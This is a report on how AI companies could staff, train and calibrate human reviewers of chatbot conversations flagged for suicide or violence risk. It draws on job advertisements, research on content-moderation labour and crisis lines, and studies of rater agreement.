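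Licensed clinicians can help when messages suggest psychosis, intoxication or confusion after an overdose. They are expensive, though, and can learn far less from a transcript than from a patient in the room. If clinicians read every case in the strict-filter example, the company would need 98 of them, and they would spend much of their time on teenagers' jokes and crime novels. They would do more good by taking the hard cases and correcting the guidance other reviewers use. The company should get legal advice on whether a clinician who reads a user's messages takes on a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*.

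Threat assessors, who use protocols such as TRAP-18, do the equivalent work for violence. Lawyers need to be on call because the rules on disclosure differ between countries, but they have no special skill in judging how dangerous someone is.

### Whom OpenAI and Anthropic hire

OpenAI's San Francisco job advertisement *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes employees who handle the company's most urgent safety cases at any hour. OpenAI looks for at least five years' experience in areas such as content moderation, investigations or fraud, and a background in incident response, escalations or dealing with law enforcement. It doesn't ask for clinical training or crisis-line experience. It offers $189,000 to $210,000 a year plus equity.

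These analysts cover every kind of harm, so a specialist in fraud might handle a suicidal user's case. OpenAI has said mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, but an analyst must first recognise a case as difficult. The company has also advertised for a psychological risk specialist, in Khosla Ventures' *Strategic Risk Analyst, Behavioral & Psychological Risk*. The specialist would study patterns in conversations about self-harm and violence and write assessments for other teams, rather than work through a queue of cases.

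Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Violence & Extremism* role combines reviewing flagged content with designing automated enforcement. Applicants need experience in threat intelligence, policy enforcement or counterterrorism, and must know SQL, a language for searching databases. The job pays $285,000 to $330,000. An analyst who does both jobs can fix a classifier after seeing its mistakes, but few people have both sets of skills, and a company could not hire hundreds of them to review flagged content.

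Both companies also use contractors. According to OpenAI's *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations*, the person hired will decide how to divide human review among automation, outsourcing firms and employees, weighing risk, quality and cost. Anthropic's *Enforcement Operations Lead* manages the company's content moderation contractors, including their quality and capacity.

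Neither advertisement makes clear which cases go to contractors. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* comes closest. Its team works on violence, and the manager must coordinate with outside vendors as well as internal teams. This suggests contractors are involved in the work, but they might supply software or review only the simplest cases. Someone who confides in ChatGPT can't tell whether an employee or a contractor would read the conversation.

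### Why companies outsource

Large outsourcing firms already have staff in many countries, so they can often supply a night shift or a team of Portuguese speakers faster than an AI company could hire one. The AI company can also add reviewers for a few months without hiring them permanently.

Outsourcing can save a company a lot of money, even without very low wages. Keeping one person reading at all hours takes about seven employees. At the midpoint of OpenAI's pay for analysts, they would earn roughly $1.4 million a year in total. Seven people working 40 hours a week for $2 an hour, the top wage at a firm that OpenAI once used in Kenya, would take home about $29,000 a year. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the analysts are senior staff and their figure is before tax. Even if the company insisted on $30 an hour for contractors, their wages would total about $437,000, less than a third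 of the analysts' pay.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama in Kenya

The Kenyan work went through Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. TIME magazine investigated the contract, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023) reproduces part of its article. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text snippets. Workers labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, which OpenAI used to develop a tool for detecting such material. They did not decide what to do about users, but a contractor in the first review tier would read some equally unpleasant things.

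Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) puts the workers' pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour. Business Today reports that pay depended on seniority and performance. It also cites a CBS interview with Naftali Wambalo, a labeller with a degree in mathematics, who said they earned less than $2 even before tax. TIME's description of the work as mentally scarring came from four anonymous employees, according to The Post Millennial's *OpenAI used Kenyan workers to filter child sex abuse, bestiality material*. Four accounts can't show how most of their colleagues felt. OpenAI did confirm that Kenyan workers had helped to build the tool.

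Sama later began a pilot project to label images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States, and soon cancelled all its work for the company. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* gives two explanations. Sama said it was concerned about the content, while employees heard that it wanted to avoid more bad publicity after an earlier TIME story about its moderation work for Facebook. Either way, OpenAI lost a supplier at short notice, and a company that depends on one contractor for its night shift needs a plan to keep its review queue staffed if that contractor leaves.

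### What labour researchers found

*Behind the Screen* (Roberts, 2014) is an early account of people who moderate social media for a living, and Roberts later published a book with the same main title. According to the Social Science Research Council, she interviewed workers from Silicon Valley to the Philippines, at small specialist firms and major platforms. Interviewing people from such different workplaces is a good way to learn how companies organise the work, but it can't show how common each experience is.

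Roberts found that platforms usually left hiring, management and pay to other firms. According to getAbstract's summary of her book, a contractor called TCX employed moderators who worked for a large company she calls MegaTech, which did not invite them to its Christmas party. This is a small slight, but a reviewer who isn't treated as a colleague may also find it harder to tell the people in charge that a rule is wrong.

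The labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). It reported severe economic, psychological and sexual harms among people working on platforms including ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Meta said it required its contractors to provide trained support on site at all hours. Equidem's interviews are much better evidence about outsourcing to poorer countries than about a contractor's office in a richer place, such as one in Texas.

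*The People Behind the Screens*, published by the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 in six countries. It found that 81% wanted more mental health support from their employer. UNI doesn't say how it found the moderators. If it relied on its member unions, people with complaints may be overrepresented, and the 81% figure may not apply to moderators in general.

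The interviews give more detail about how contracts work. Some moderators earned up to half their pay from productivity bonuses, which reward closing difficult cases quickly. Two moderators could switch off the most disturbing material, but they often then received little or no work and no pay while they waited, so the option does not protect anyone who relies on the income. Moderators who had moved abroad often depended on their employer for a work permit, so losing the job could also mean leaving the country.

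Secrecy agreements can stop workers from getting help. A moderator in Colombia told Jacobin (*The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation*, 2025) about having nightmares but being afraid to discuss the content in therapy. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Antonio Casilli, who co-wrote a study of European click workers for a left-wing group in the European Parliament, describes their contracts as "NDAs disguised as work contracts". Reviewers of private chats need to keep users' identities secret, but they don't need to keep quiet about their pay, their health or a supervisor who ignores urgent cases.

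### How crisis lines find and keep counsellors

The best recent figures come from Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. They invited one leader from each of the network's 206 centres to complete a survey in mid-2025, and 159 did. At 74% of these centres all the counsellors were paid staff, 25% used a mixture of paid staff and volunteers, and one centre relied entirely on volunteers.

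The paper also describes an earlier study of several centres in which volunteers, who worked many fewer hours a week than paid staff, were less likely to work with callers at imminent risk and more likely to send emergency services without consent. Counsellors who spent more hours on calls did better whether or not they were paid. AI companies may likewise find that a psychiatrist who looks at two cases a month judges them worse than a less qualified person who does the work every day. OpenAI seems to have recognised something similar, since it expects managers to spend 20–30% of their time on cases (*Safety Response Operations Lead*).

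Growth has strained the network. Contacts rose from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, and 71% of the leaders who answered a question about staffing levels said their centre had too few staff. About four in five found it difficult to keep staff. Leaders who want more funding have a reason to report shortages, but other evidence also suggests them. In Nebraska, vacancies outnumbered employees in 12 of the first 16 months, according to Good Morning America's *As 988 centers struggle to hire, burnout plagues some crisis staff*. One counsellor's shifts grew from eight hours to twelve.

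Turnover among new hotline counsellors can reach 60% in the first three months, according to reporting cited in Fichter's *Crisis Hotline Counselors Want Better Training*. Tradeoffs (2022) reported that, to attract applicants, many centres raised starting salaries by as much as 30% around the launch of 988 and offered more remote work.

Counsellors may also leave because they can't get help. One Lifeline centre never operates with fewer than two counsellors and a supervisor, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Happens When You Call 988*, but on a busy shift a supervisor could have far more than two counsellors to support. In a survey of 47 counsellors for CrisisCrowd's *Author's Note*, only 41% felt they could always get a supervisor's help on a difficult call. CrisisCrowd recruited them through social media posts and LinkedIn messages, and warns against drawing conclusions about counsellors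 in general. Even so, a company should measure how long reviewers wait for a supervisor, because a good ratio of supervisors to reviewers doesn't help when the supervisors are unavailable.

Matthews and colleagues also found that leaders reported trouble keeping staff at 63% of the centres that answered only 988 contacts, compared with 83% of those that also answered other lines, such as numbers for reporting potholes or finding food. Only 27 centres were in the first group, and they may differ in other ways, but the result is a reason for AI companies to be cautious about having one team handle fraud, privacy complaints and suicide.

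### Recent cuts to human moderation

While AI companies are hiring, social media companies are dismissing moderators. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds in London. In July 2026, TikTok cut trust and safety staff in Singapore for the second year running and told The Straits Times that it was moving parts of its workforce into central hubs (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). TikTok did not attribute the Singapore cuts to AI.

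The following month TikTok announced that it would close its Nashville office, cutting 250 jobs, including moderators' (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). In Dublin it planned to create 320 jobs but still lose about 300 workers overall (The Irish Times, 2026, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*). RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that the company might also outsource more of the work.

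In March 2026, Meta said it would use fewer contractors from outside firms and rely more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

TikTok says its automated systems account for more than 97% of the videos it removes. It removed over 188 million in the second quarter of 2026, so the rest could be more than five million videos. The percentage also leaves out harmful videos that nobody removed. An AI company should be wary of using a figure like this to justify a smaller review team, because the AI company's mistakes are much harder to undo. The cuts have left many experienced moderators looking for work, and an AI company could hire them directly.

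### Is outsourcing itself the problem?

A good test of how much harm comes from outsourcing would compare employees and contractors who do the same job for the same company. UNI doesn't separate its survey results by type of employer, so they don't allow this comparison. We can still ask which problems a better contract would solve.

A client can change low wages, speed bonuses and broad secrecy agreements. UNI says technology companies largely determine the training, tools, policies and performance measures that contractors use, so those companies could presumably set a minimum wage too. The outsourcing firm Teleperformance signed an agreement with UNI in 2022 that protects workers' right to organise, and its moderators in Colombia have since won a collective contract. UNI has an interest in presenting the agreement as a success and gives no figures for pay or turnover from before and after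 it. But the Colombian contract shows that outsourced moderators can negotiate.

The 988 Lifeline also relies on independent centres, but its administrator holds them all to the same rules on supervision and dispatches. An AI company could be equally strict with a contractor.

Direct employment doesn't solve every problem either. TikTok's own staff lost their jobs, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly overruled employees on Van Rootselaar's account. A contractor's reviewer, though, might never have reached those leaders.

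Outsourcing has other problems that even a generous contract doesn't remove. A contractor that could lose its client has a reason to hide mistakes, and UNI reports that some workers who complained or tried to organise faced threats to move the work to another country. When a contract ends, the client also loses people who have learned from thousands of difficult cases. These risks are tolerable when reviewers are closing obvious false alarms, but not when they are deciding whether to send police to someone's home. The harms researchers found seem to come mostly from the terms of outsourcing, but a company that outsources can accept bad terms more easily and has more difficulty hearing about them.

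A company that outsources its first tier should therefore pay for time worked, without bonuses for speed, and guarantee the contract for long enough that workers can plan their lives. The secrecy agreement should let them speak to a therapist, a union or a regulator as long as they don't identify users. Any reviewer should be able to send a case directly to one of the company's own employees, even if the contractor's manager disagrees.

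### Locations and languages

If all the reviewers are in San Francisco, somebody has to work through the night, but a second team in Singapore can cover 2 a.m. San Francisco time in its late afternoon or early evening. OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst* advertises a Singapore post with a fixed weekend shift, for example from Saturday to Wednesday. A fixed shift is more predictable than calling people in at weekends, and it should help prevent weekend backlogs. A case can be lost at each handover between sites, so the outgoing reviewer should remain responsible for it until someone at the other site accepts it.

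Allowing reviewers to work from home widens the choice of applicants. Matthews and colleagues found that 76% of centres allowing it had difficulty recruiting, compared with 89% of those that didn't. But the people a reviewer lives with should not be able to see a user's suicidal messages. A company could let reviewers do some training or policy work from home and keep live cases in the office.

Reviewers sometimes need to know a user's culture as well as the language. Roberts describes how MegaTech sent some moderation to India, where a worker might remove an American family's beach photograph because people in it were wearing bikinis. Messages about distress can be misread in the same way. A Brazilian who writes "quero sumir", or "I want to disappear", may be embarrassed about a party or thinking about suicide, and the reviewer can't tell which from a literal translation. Machine translation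 is adequate for ranking cases and closing the most obvious false alarms. But before the company alerts a relative or calls the police, someone who grew up with the language should read the original, unless the delay could be fatal.

### A sample staffing plan for three tiers

The plan below uses the strict-filter example, in which reviewers receive 1,810 cases a day. The first tier passes on the 648 serious cases it recognises and about 50 harmless ones, and the second tier sends 40 of these to the third. The case numbers and reading times are invented, and the assumptions about shifts and leave are the same as before. The company needs 186 reviewers, not counting supervisors. The earlier estimate of 98 covered only the first reading. A reviewer in any tier who sees signs of an attempt in progress should contact the third tier immediately instead of passing the case up one level at a time.

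| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Close false alarms and pass on possible danger | Assess the danger and decide on notifications | Decide on police referrals and welfare checks |
| Background | Generalists, including former social media moderators | Former crisis-line counsellors and investigators | Threat assessors and licensed clinicians, with a senior decision-maker and lawyers on call |
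| Employer | The company, or a contractor on the terms above | The company | The company, with outside specialists for rare problems |
| Location | Two or three sites in different time zones | The same sites | At least two time zones, with someone always on duty |
| Language | Native speakers for the main languages, translation for others | A native speaker before any notification | A native speaker before any referral, unless the delay could cost a life |
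| Cases a day | 1,810 | About 700 | 40 |
| Average time per case | 11 minutes | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Staff | 98 | 70 | 18 |

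## Training reviewers and testing their judgement

The staffing estimates showed that improving reviewers' accuracy can catch a larger number of serious cases than hiring more reviewers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a training course or a pass mark for its reviewers. The course proposed below borrows from crisis lines and from research on how clinicians rate chatbot conversations.

### A training course in nine stages

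| Stage | What the trainee does | What the trainee must show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Learns the rules, the possible outcomes and who may decide on each | Picks the right rule and review tier for short written cases |
| Signs of risk | Learns the signs of suicide and violence | Finds the important messages in a long conversation and lists what remains unknown |
| Fiction and dark humour | Compares conversations that contain the same alarming sentence | Tells the harmless ones from the others and gives reasons from the text |
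| Culture and language | Works through cases with native speakers | Recognises when a phrase needs a native speaker |
| Test cases | Decides 200 cases alone | Catches at least 90 of 100 serious cases, including every attempt in progress, and wrongly escalates at most 10 of 100 harmless ones |
| Shadowing | Reads live cases beside an experienced reviewer | Decides before hearing the reviewer's answer, and can explain any difference |
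| Supervised live work | Decides live cases, with a supervisor checking each decision before it takes effect | Needs few corrections, and none on urgent cases, for two weeks |
| Sign-off | Decides a fresh set of test cases | Satisfies an assessor who did not train them |
| Refreshers | Takes a short test every few months and after each policy change | Stays above the pass mark or returns to supervised work |

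Policy comes first because a trainee can't sensibly decide whether to escalate a case without knowing what escalation may do to the user.

For suicide, the course can use the four factors that 988 Lifeline counsellors assess: desire, intent, capability and buffers. Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers*, explain that a desire to die is common among callers and by itself is only a weak sign of immediate danger. They worry more when it appears with intent or capability. Capability includes past attempts, access to means, current intoxication and a loss of the fear that normally holds people back. But Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, knew of no study that had tested how much these factors contribute to imminent risk. Trainees should therefore look for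 the factors without adding them up into a score. For violence, the course can use the warning behaviours in TRAP-18 in the same way.

The company also needs one written set of definitions, because published ones differ. The standards by Joiner and colleagues count past suicide attempts as capability. The call-monitoring form in *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, draws on those standards but lists past attempts under intent.

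Reviewers are best taught to assess fiction with paired examples. Suppose two users write, "By Sunday it will all be over," and both say it is for a story. One asks ChatGPT to make the line less melodramatic, then moves on to the next chapter. The other never asks about the writing, and the main character has the user's own job, street and medication. A trainee who learns only that novelists are harmless will dismiss both cases. Trainees should also see the whole conversation, because the alarming sentence is the same in each.

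Native speakers should write the cases for their own languages. Translated American cases would test whether a reviewer can recognise American distress in Portuguese.

New reviewers should probably work under supervision for weeks. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, describe a study in which callers' suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls handled by crisis-line workers with more than 140 hours of call experience and 12.2% of calls handled by those with less. Someone who reads cases for 5.5 hours a day would reach 140 hours in about five weeks. Weaker workers may have left before reaching 140 hours, so the figure is a rough guide to when a reviewer is ready.

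### How often crisis-line workers failed to ask about suicide

Thorough training on a subject may not change what people do at work. In 2003 and 2004, observers listened silently to 2,611 calls at 14 centres in a US suicide helpline network. Mishara, Chagnon and Daigle (2007), in *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention*, concluded that the helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk.

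In 723 (50.5%) of the 1,431 crisis calls that the researchers analysed, the helper never asked about suicide. Joiner and colleagues report that another 474 callers in the study either answered a question about suicide or brought up suicidal thoughts themselves, but in 46% of those calls the helper did not ask about means. They also report that helpers knew 159 callers were considering suicide and had chosen a method, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was already in progress.

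Hoffberg and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias. That is a serious problem for its findings on whether the calls helped people, but much less so for its count of how often helpers asked a question, especially as the observers agreed closely. The calls are old, however. When researchers monitored 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines in 2014, workers at centres in the Lifeline network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. Even the Lifeline workers asked about past attempts in only 27% of calls.

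Helpers can also miss what callers tell them. Joiner and colleagues describe a follow-up of 801 callers whom crisis centres had classed as non-suicidal. Fifty-two said they were having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of them said they had told the crisis worker.

### What ASIST training changed

The Lifeline used Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a two-day group course that includes role play, to try to improve its counsellors' work. Its evaluators randomly assigned 18 centres to three training dates, according to the research-grant database Grantome. Centres still waiting for the course served as a comparison. In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) analysed 1,507 monitored calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centres in 2008 and 2009.

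By the end of the call, the odds that a caller seemed less suicidal were 1.74 times as high with a trained counsellor as with an untrained one. For example, if 40% of callers improved with untrained counsellors, about 54% would improve with trained ones. Trained counsellors' callers also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. Trained counsellors were more likely to explore reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying.

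Counsellors who had taken the ASIST course were no more likely than those who hadn't to ask about suicide plans, preparations, intent or earlier attempts. SPRC's *ASIST’s Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) adds that both groups left out such questions too often.

Hoffberg and colleagues consider this trial the strongest evidence on the immediate effects of crisis lines, with a moderate risk of bias. The observers judged callers' moods only during the call, so the trial can't show whether fewer people later attempted suicide. It also gives little guidance on when to schedule refresher training. According to Jaycox and colleagues' summary, the time since training made no difference to the results, but the monitoring lasted only about 18 months.

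### What carries over to people who read transcripts

A reviewer who can't ask the user about means, a date or a previous suicide attempt can still check whether the user has mentioned them. The equivalent of Mishara's finding would be a reviewer who reads a worrying message, forms an impression and never makes that check.

ASIST mostly improved how counsellors talked with callers, and reviewers don't talk with users. It didn't improve risk assessment, which reviewers do need. A company could reasonably give the course to staff who phone trusted contacts, but it shouldn't assume that a reviewer who has taken it will search a transcript more thoroughly.

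A company should not judge a training course by how much reviewers like it. *The experiences of ‘Suicide Prevention Champions’ in the UK National Health Service* cites a Glasgow programme in which all 401 professionals who took Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) said they would recommend it. A better measure would be how often reviewers find a mention of an earlier suicide attempt placed 60 messages back in a test case.

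The simplest remedy for skipped checks is a form that reviewers must complete before they can close a case. They would record whether a suicide attempt may be in progress, and whether the user has mentioned a method, access to it, a time, an earlier attempt or anyone who could help. Reviewers might start ticking boxes without reading the conversation, so each answer should link to the message that supports it.

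### Why interview questions fit a chat log badly

Crisis workers and clinicians already have structured questions for assessing suicide risk, the best known of which are in the Columbia Protocol, or Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. The first two questions in its short version are whether someone has wished to be dead and whether they have thought about killing themselves. Anyone who says yes to the second also answers questions about method, intention to act and a detailed plan. Everyone answers a question about suicidal behaviour and when it happened.

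In *Deprexis for Veteran Depression*, a trial with US veterans, trained staff phoned participants whose answers had shown elevated risk and screened them with the Columbia scale. The screen was positive if the person had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or had shown suicidal behaviour in the past three months. A licensed psychologist then made a fuller evaluation. The procedure is easy to follow because each answer determines the next step.

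A chat log may contain none of the answers. For example, a woman might ask ChatGPT how to leave her dog to a neighbour, say that she wants the letter ready by Friday and won't be around to check it, and later mention that she still has the tablets from last time.

| Interview question | Relevant words in the log | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Have you wished you were dead? | None | Unknown; silence is not a "no" |
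| Have you thought about killing yourself? | She won't be around | Possibly, or she may be moving abroad |
| Have you thought about how? | She still has the tablets | Possibly, or they may be for an old illness |
| Do you intend to act? | She wants the letter by Friday | Possibly, or she may be travelling that day |
| Have you ever tried to end your life? | "Last time" | Possibly, with no date |

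An interviewer could settle all five questions in a minute or two, but a reviewer has only the log. A reviewer who entered "no" for anything the log didn't mention would rate the user as safe, and one who entered "yes" for every hint would send her case to the top tier. The form therefore needs at least four answers: stated, implied, denied and not mentioned. A company that changes the scale this way can't rely on studies of the original to show that the new version works.

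People can apply the Columbia scale to a record if someone has already asked its questions. In *Using Voice Biomarkers to Classify Suicide Risk in Adult Telehealth Callers*, six psychologists rated a sample of 100 helpline calls and agreed almost perfectly. They couldn't question the callers, but a call counted as imminent risk only if the caller had answered yes to questions about suicidal thoughts, a plan and available means. The study compared only low-risk and imminent-risk calls, which probably made agreement easier.

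Chatbots often fail to ask whether a user is suicidal or currently unsafe. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged 90 simulated conversations and marked half as potentially harmful because the chatbot had not established this. Newer chatbots may do better. A chatbot that asks directly also gives the reviewer something to assess.

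### Building test cases

A test case needs an answer that experts have agreed on, because the writer's own answer may not match their judgement. Bentley and colleagues assigned each of their simulated users a level of suicide risk, and clinicians who read the conversations chose the same level in 71.6% of their ratings. When the clinicians chose a different level, it was nearly always lower. A company that marked trainees against the assigned levels would have failed some of them for agreeing with clinicians.

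The clinicians found the simulated users' way of writing only somewhat realistic, and some noticed that the users repeated themselves. Reviewers who train only on such cases may learn to recognise despair only as language models portray it. Real conversations are more useful, but the people who wrote them didn't expect them to be used for training. A company could ask users for permission, remove identifying details, and use simulated cases for situations it can't otherwise cover.

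A weak trainee can pass a short test by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and the test contains 20 serious cases. A trainee who would recognise only 80% of serious cases in the long run has about a one in five chance of passing. With 100 serious cases, the chance falls below one in 100. The test also needs plenty of harmless cases, because otherwise a trainee could pass by escalating everything. At the reading times used earlier (18 minutes for a serious case and five for a harmless one), 100 of each would take about seven working days. That is a long test, but discovering the trainee's weakness on live cases would be worse.

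### Measuring whether reviewers agree

Suppose a company gives the same 200 cases to two reviewers, who decide separately.

| | Second reviewer escalates | Second reviewer dismisses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer escalates | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer dismisses | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Two reviewers judge the same 200 cases and agree on 180, or 90%. Someone who dismissed all 200 without reading them would also agree with the first reviewer on 180, because that reviewer escalates only 20. The two reviewers agree on only ten of the 30 cases that at least one of them escalates.

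Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if both reviewers escalated at their usual rates but picked cases at random. Each reviewer escalates 10% of cases, so by chance they would both escalate 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both dismiss 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes *p*ₑ 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the person who dismissed everything would score.

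If each reviewer had escalated half the cases, chance agreement would have been only 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Raw agreement overstates reviewers' consistency when events are rare, because most of it comes from harmless cases that hardly anyone would escalate.

Kappa, by contrast, can be low even for good reviewers when serious cases are rare. Two reviewers might each catch 90% of serious cases, wrongly escalate 2% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the cases are serious, they agree on 89% and kappa is 0.78. If one case in 100 is serious, they agree on 96% but kappa falls to 0.27, even though both reviewers are as accurate as before. A company should therefore report all four counts from the table and compare kappas only between similar sets of cases. It should also use more than 200 cases if it can, because with a sample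 that size, a measured kappa of 0.44 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right. Two reviewers who have learned that calm messages are safe would agree about the woman with the dog, and both might be wrong.

### How often clinicians agree about chatbot conversations

Trained clinicians often disagree too. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 transcripts of chatbot conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave exactly the same answer in 89.4% of comparisons across the main part of the rubric, which mostly concerned the chatbot's behaviour. Judging the severity of the user's suicide risk is much closer to a reviewer's job, and there they agreed only 65.7% of the time, but they agreed 83.9% of the time on the severity of self-harm.

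In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if they judged half the responses desirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they judged 80% desirable. OpenAI didn't publish the share judged desirable, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement was due to chance.

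Bentley and colleagues got better agreement from six experienced clinicians after training and calibration, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. This measure also corrects for chance but can handle more than two raters. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's safety. They were unanimous on about 75% of these judgements and split two to one on nearly all the rest. The most common disagreement was between one clinician who considered the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another who thought it potentially very harmful.

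*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found far less agreement. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. Their intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses instead of from the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Many researchers regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

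The most encouraging figures come from *Beyond the Flag* (2026), in which three psychiatrists sorted posts into four levels of suicide risk. Their weighted kappas, which measure agreement and penalise large disagreements more than small ones, were 0.94 to 0.96, and no two labels for the same post were more than one level apart. But the test covered only 20 posts, and a single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 in the collection.

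These results vary partly because the tasks differed. Jafari's psychiatrists judged what makes a good answer, which depends on their views about treatment, whereas the raters in *Beyond the Flag* only placed posts on a scale. Reviewers do both kinds of work. After training, they should usually agree on whether a user has described a plan, but they may not agree as often on whether to alert a relative.

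### Calibration meetings

In a calibration meeting, reviewers compare their decisions on the same cases and work out why they differed. Each reviewer should judge about ten cases alone beforehand, because otherwise the group may follow its most senior member. The leader then shows how many reviewers made each decision, without naming them, and spends most of the hour on the cases where they disagreed.

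Kappa doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. Suppose the first reviewer in the earlier example had escalated 20 cases alone and the second none. They would still agree on 90% of cases, and kappa would be 0.46, almost the same as before. But the first reviewer would now have a lower threshold for escalating than the second, which a clearer rule might fix. When each escalates ten cases that the other dismisses, they are probably noticing different things and need to go through the transcripts together.

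Reviewers benefit from settling the facts before discussing what to do. When two of Jaycox and colleagues' observers monitored the same 18 crisis calls, they agreed on 80–94% of the answers about current suicidal thoughts, past thoughts and past attempts. They agreed much less about whether the counsellor was respectful or had connected with the caller. Reviewers can first identify which messages mention a method, then discuss how worried to be.

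The meetings should continue after training, since standards can drift. Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha fell slightly, from 0.81 for the first set to 0.77 for all three, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it would have fallen further without the checks. A company should measure improvement on new cases, because people who have just discussed a case will naturally agree about it.

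### When the experts still disagree

Researchers usually need one answer per case, so they choose a way to break ties. Bentley and colleagues took the majority view and used the psychologist's rating for the one judgement on which all three clinicians differed. Vowels and colleagues took the most common answer and two members of the research team reviewed ties and discrepancies against the transcript.

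Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists and found that each had a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. The paper argues that averaging their scores can hide these differences and produce a number that represents none of them. The problem is even plainer for a review team, which can't average a decision to alert a user's sister with a decision not to.

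The company has to find out why the experts disagree. If they interpret a rule differently, it should rewrite the rule. If the log lacks a crucial fact, the company should teach reviewers to record the gap and, where possible, have someone ask the user. If the experts agree on the facts but still want different outcomes, more training won't help. Senior staff must then choose a policy, preferably after hearing from people who have been suicidal, and write down the arguments against it.

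The company should store the experts' votes with each test case and fail trainees only on cases where the experts were unanimous. If a trainee sides with one psychiatrist against two, either the trainee or the majority may be wrong. Disputed cases are better used for discussion in meetings.

If two reviewers on a live case disagree about a notification or a referral, they should send the case to the next tier with both opinions attached rather than wait for a meeting. If they disagree about whether an attempt is already in progress, they should assume it is until someone more senior decides otherwise.

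## Preventing errors and fatigue during review

Even well-trained reviewers can make mistakes on a live queue, where they are short of time and an automated system has already flagged every case. The table lists four problems that researchers have studied in other jobs and ways a company could spot each one in its own records.

| Problem | What a reviewer might do | Sign in the company's data |
|---|---|---|
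| Automation bias | Escalate a crime novel because the classifier gave it a high score | More mistakes when the score on the screen is wrong than when there is no score |
| Missing rare cases | Dismiss a real plan after a long run of false alarms | Reviewers recognise fewer test cases when fewer of the cases around them are serious |
| Alert fatigue | Skim a type of flag that is usually false | Reading times fall and wrong dismissals rise as that type of flag becomes more common |
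| Decision fatigue | Choose the easiest or safest option late in a stretch of work | Decisions on similar cases change with the time since a break |

The closest working parallel to reviewing chatbot conversations is probably Gaggle, an American company that monitors what students write on their school accounts.

### Gaggle's reviewers

Gaggle's software flags possible signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. Contractors check the flags and pass anything worrying to a smaller team of employees, who alert the school. Keierleber (2022) interviewed eight former reviewers for *Meet the gatekeepers of students’ private lives*. Gaggle had up to 600 contractors at a time and about two dozen employees. The contractors earned $10 an hour and felt pressure to review 300 incidents an hour, or one every 12 seconds. They described their training as a slideshow and an online quiz.

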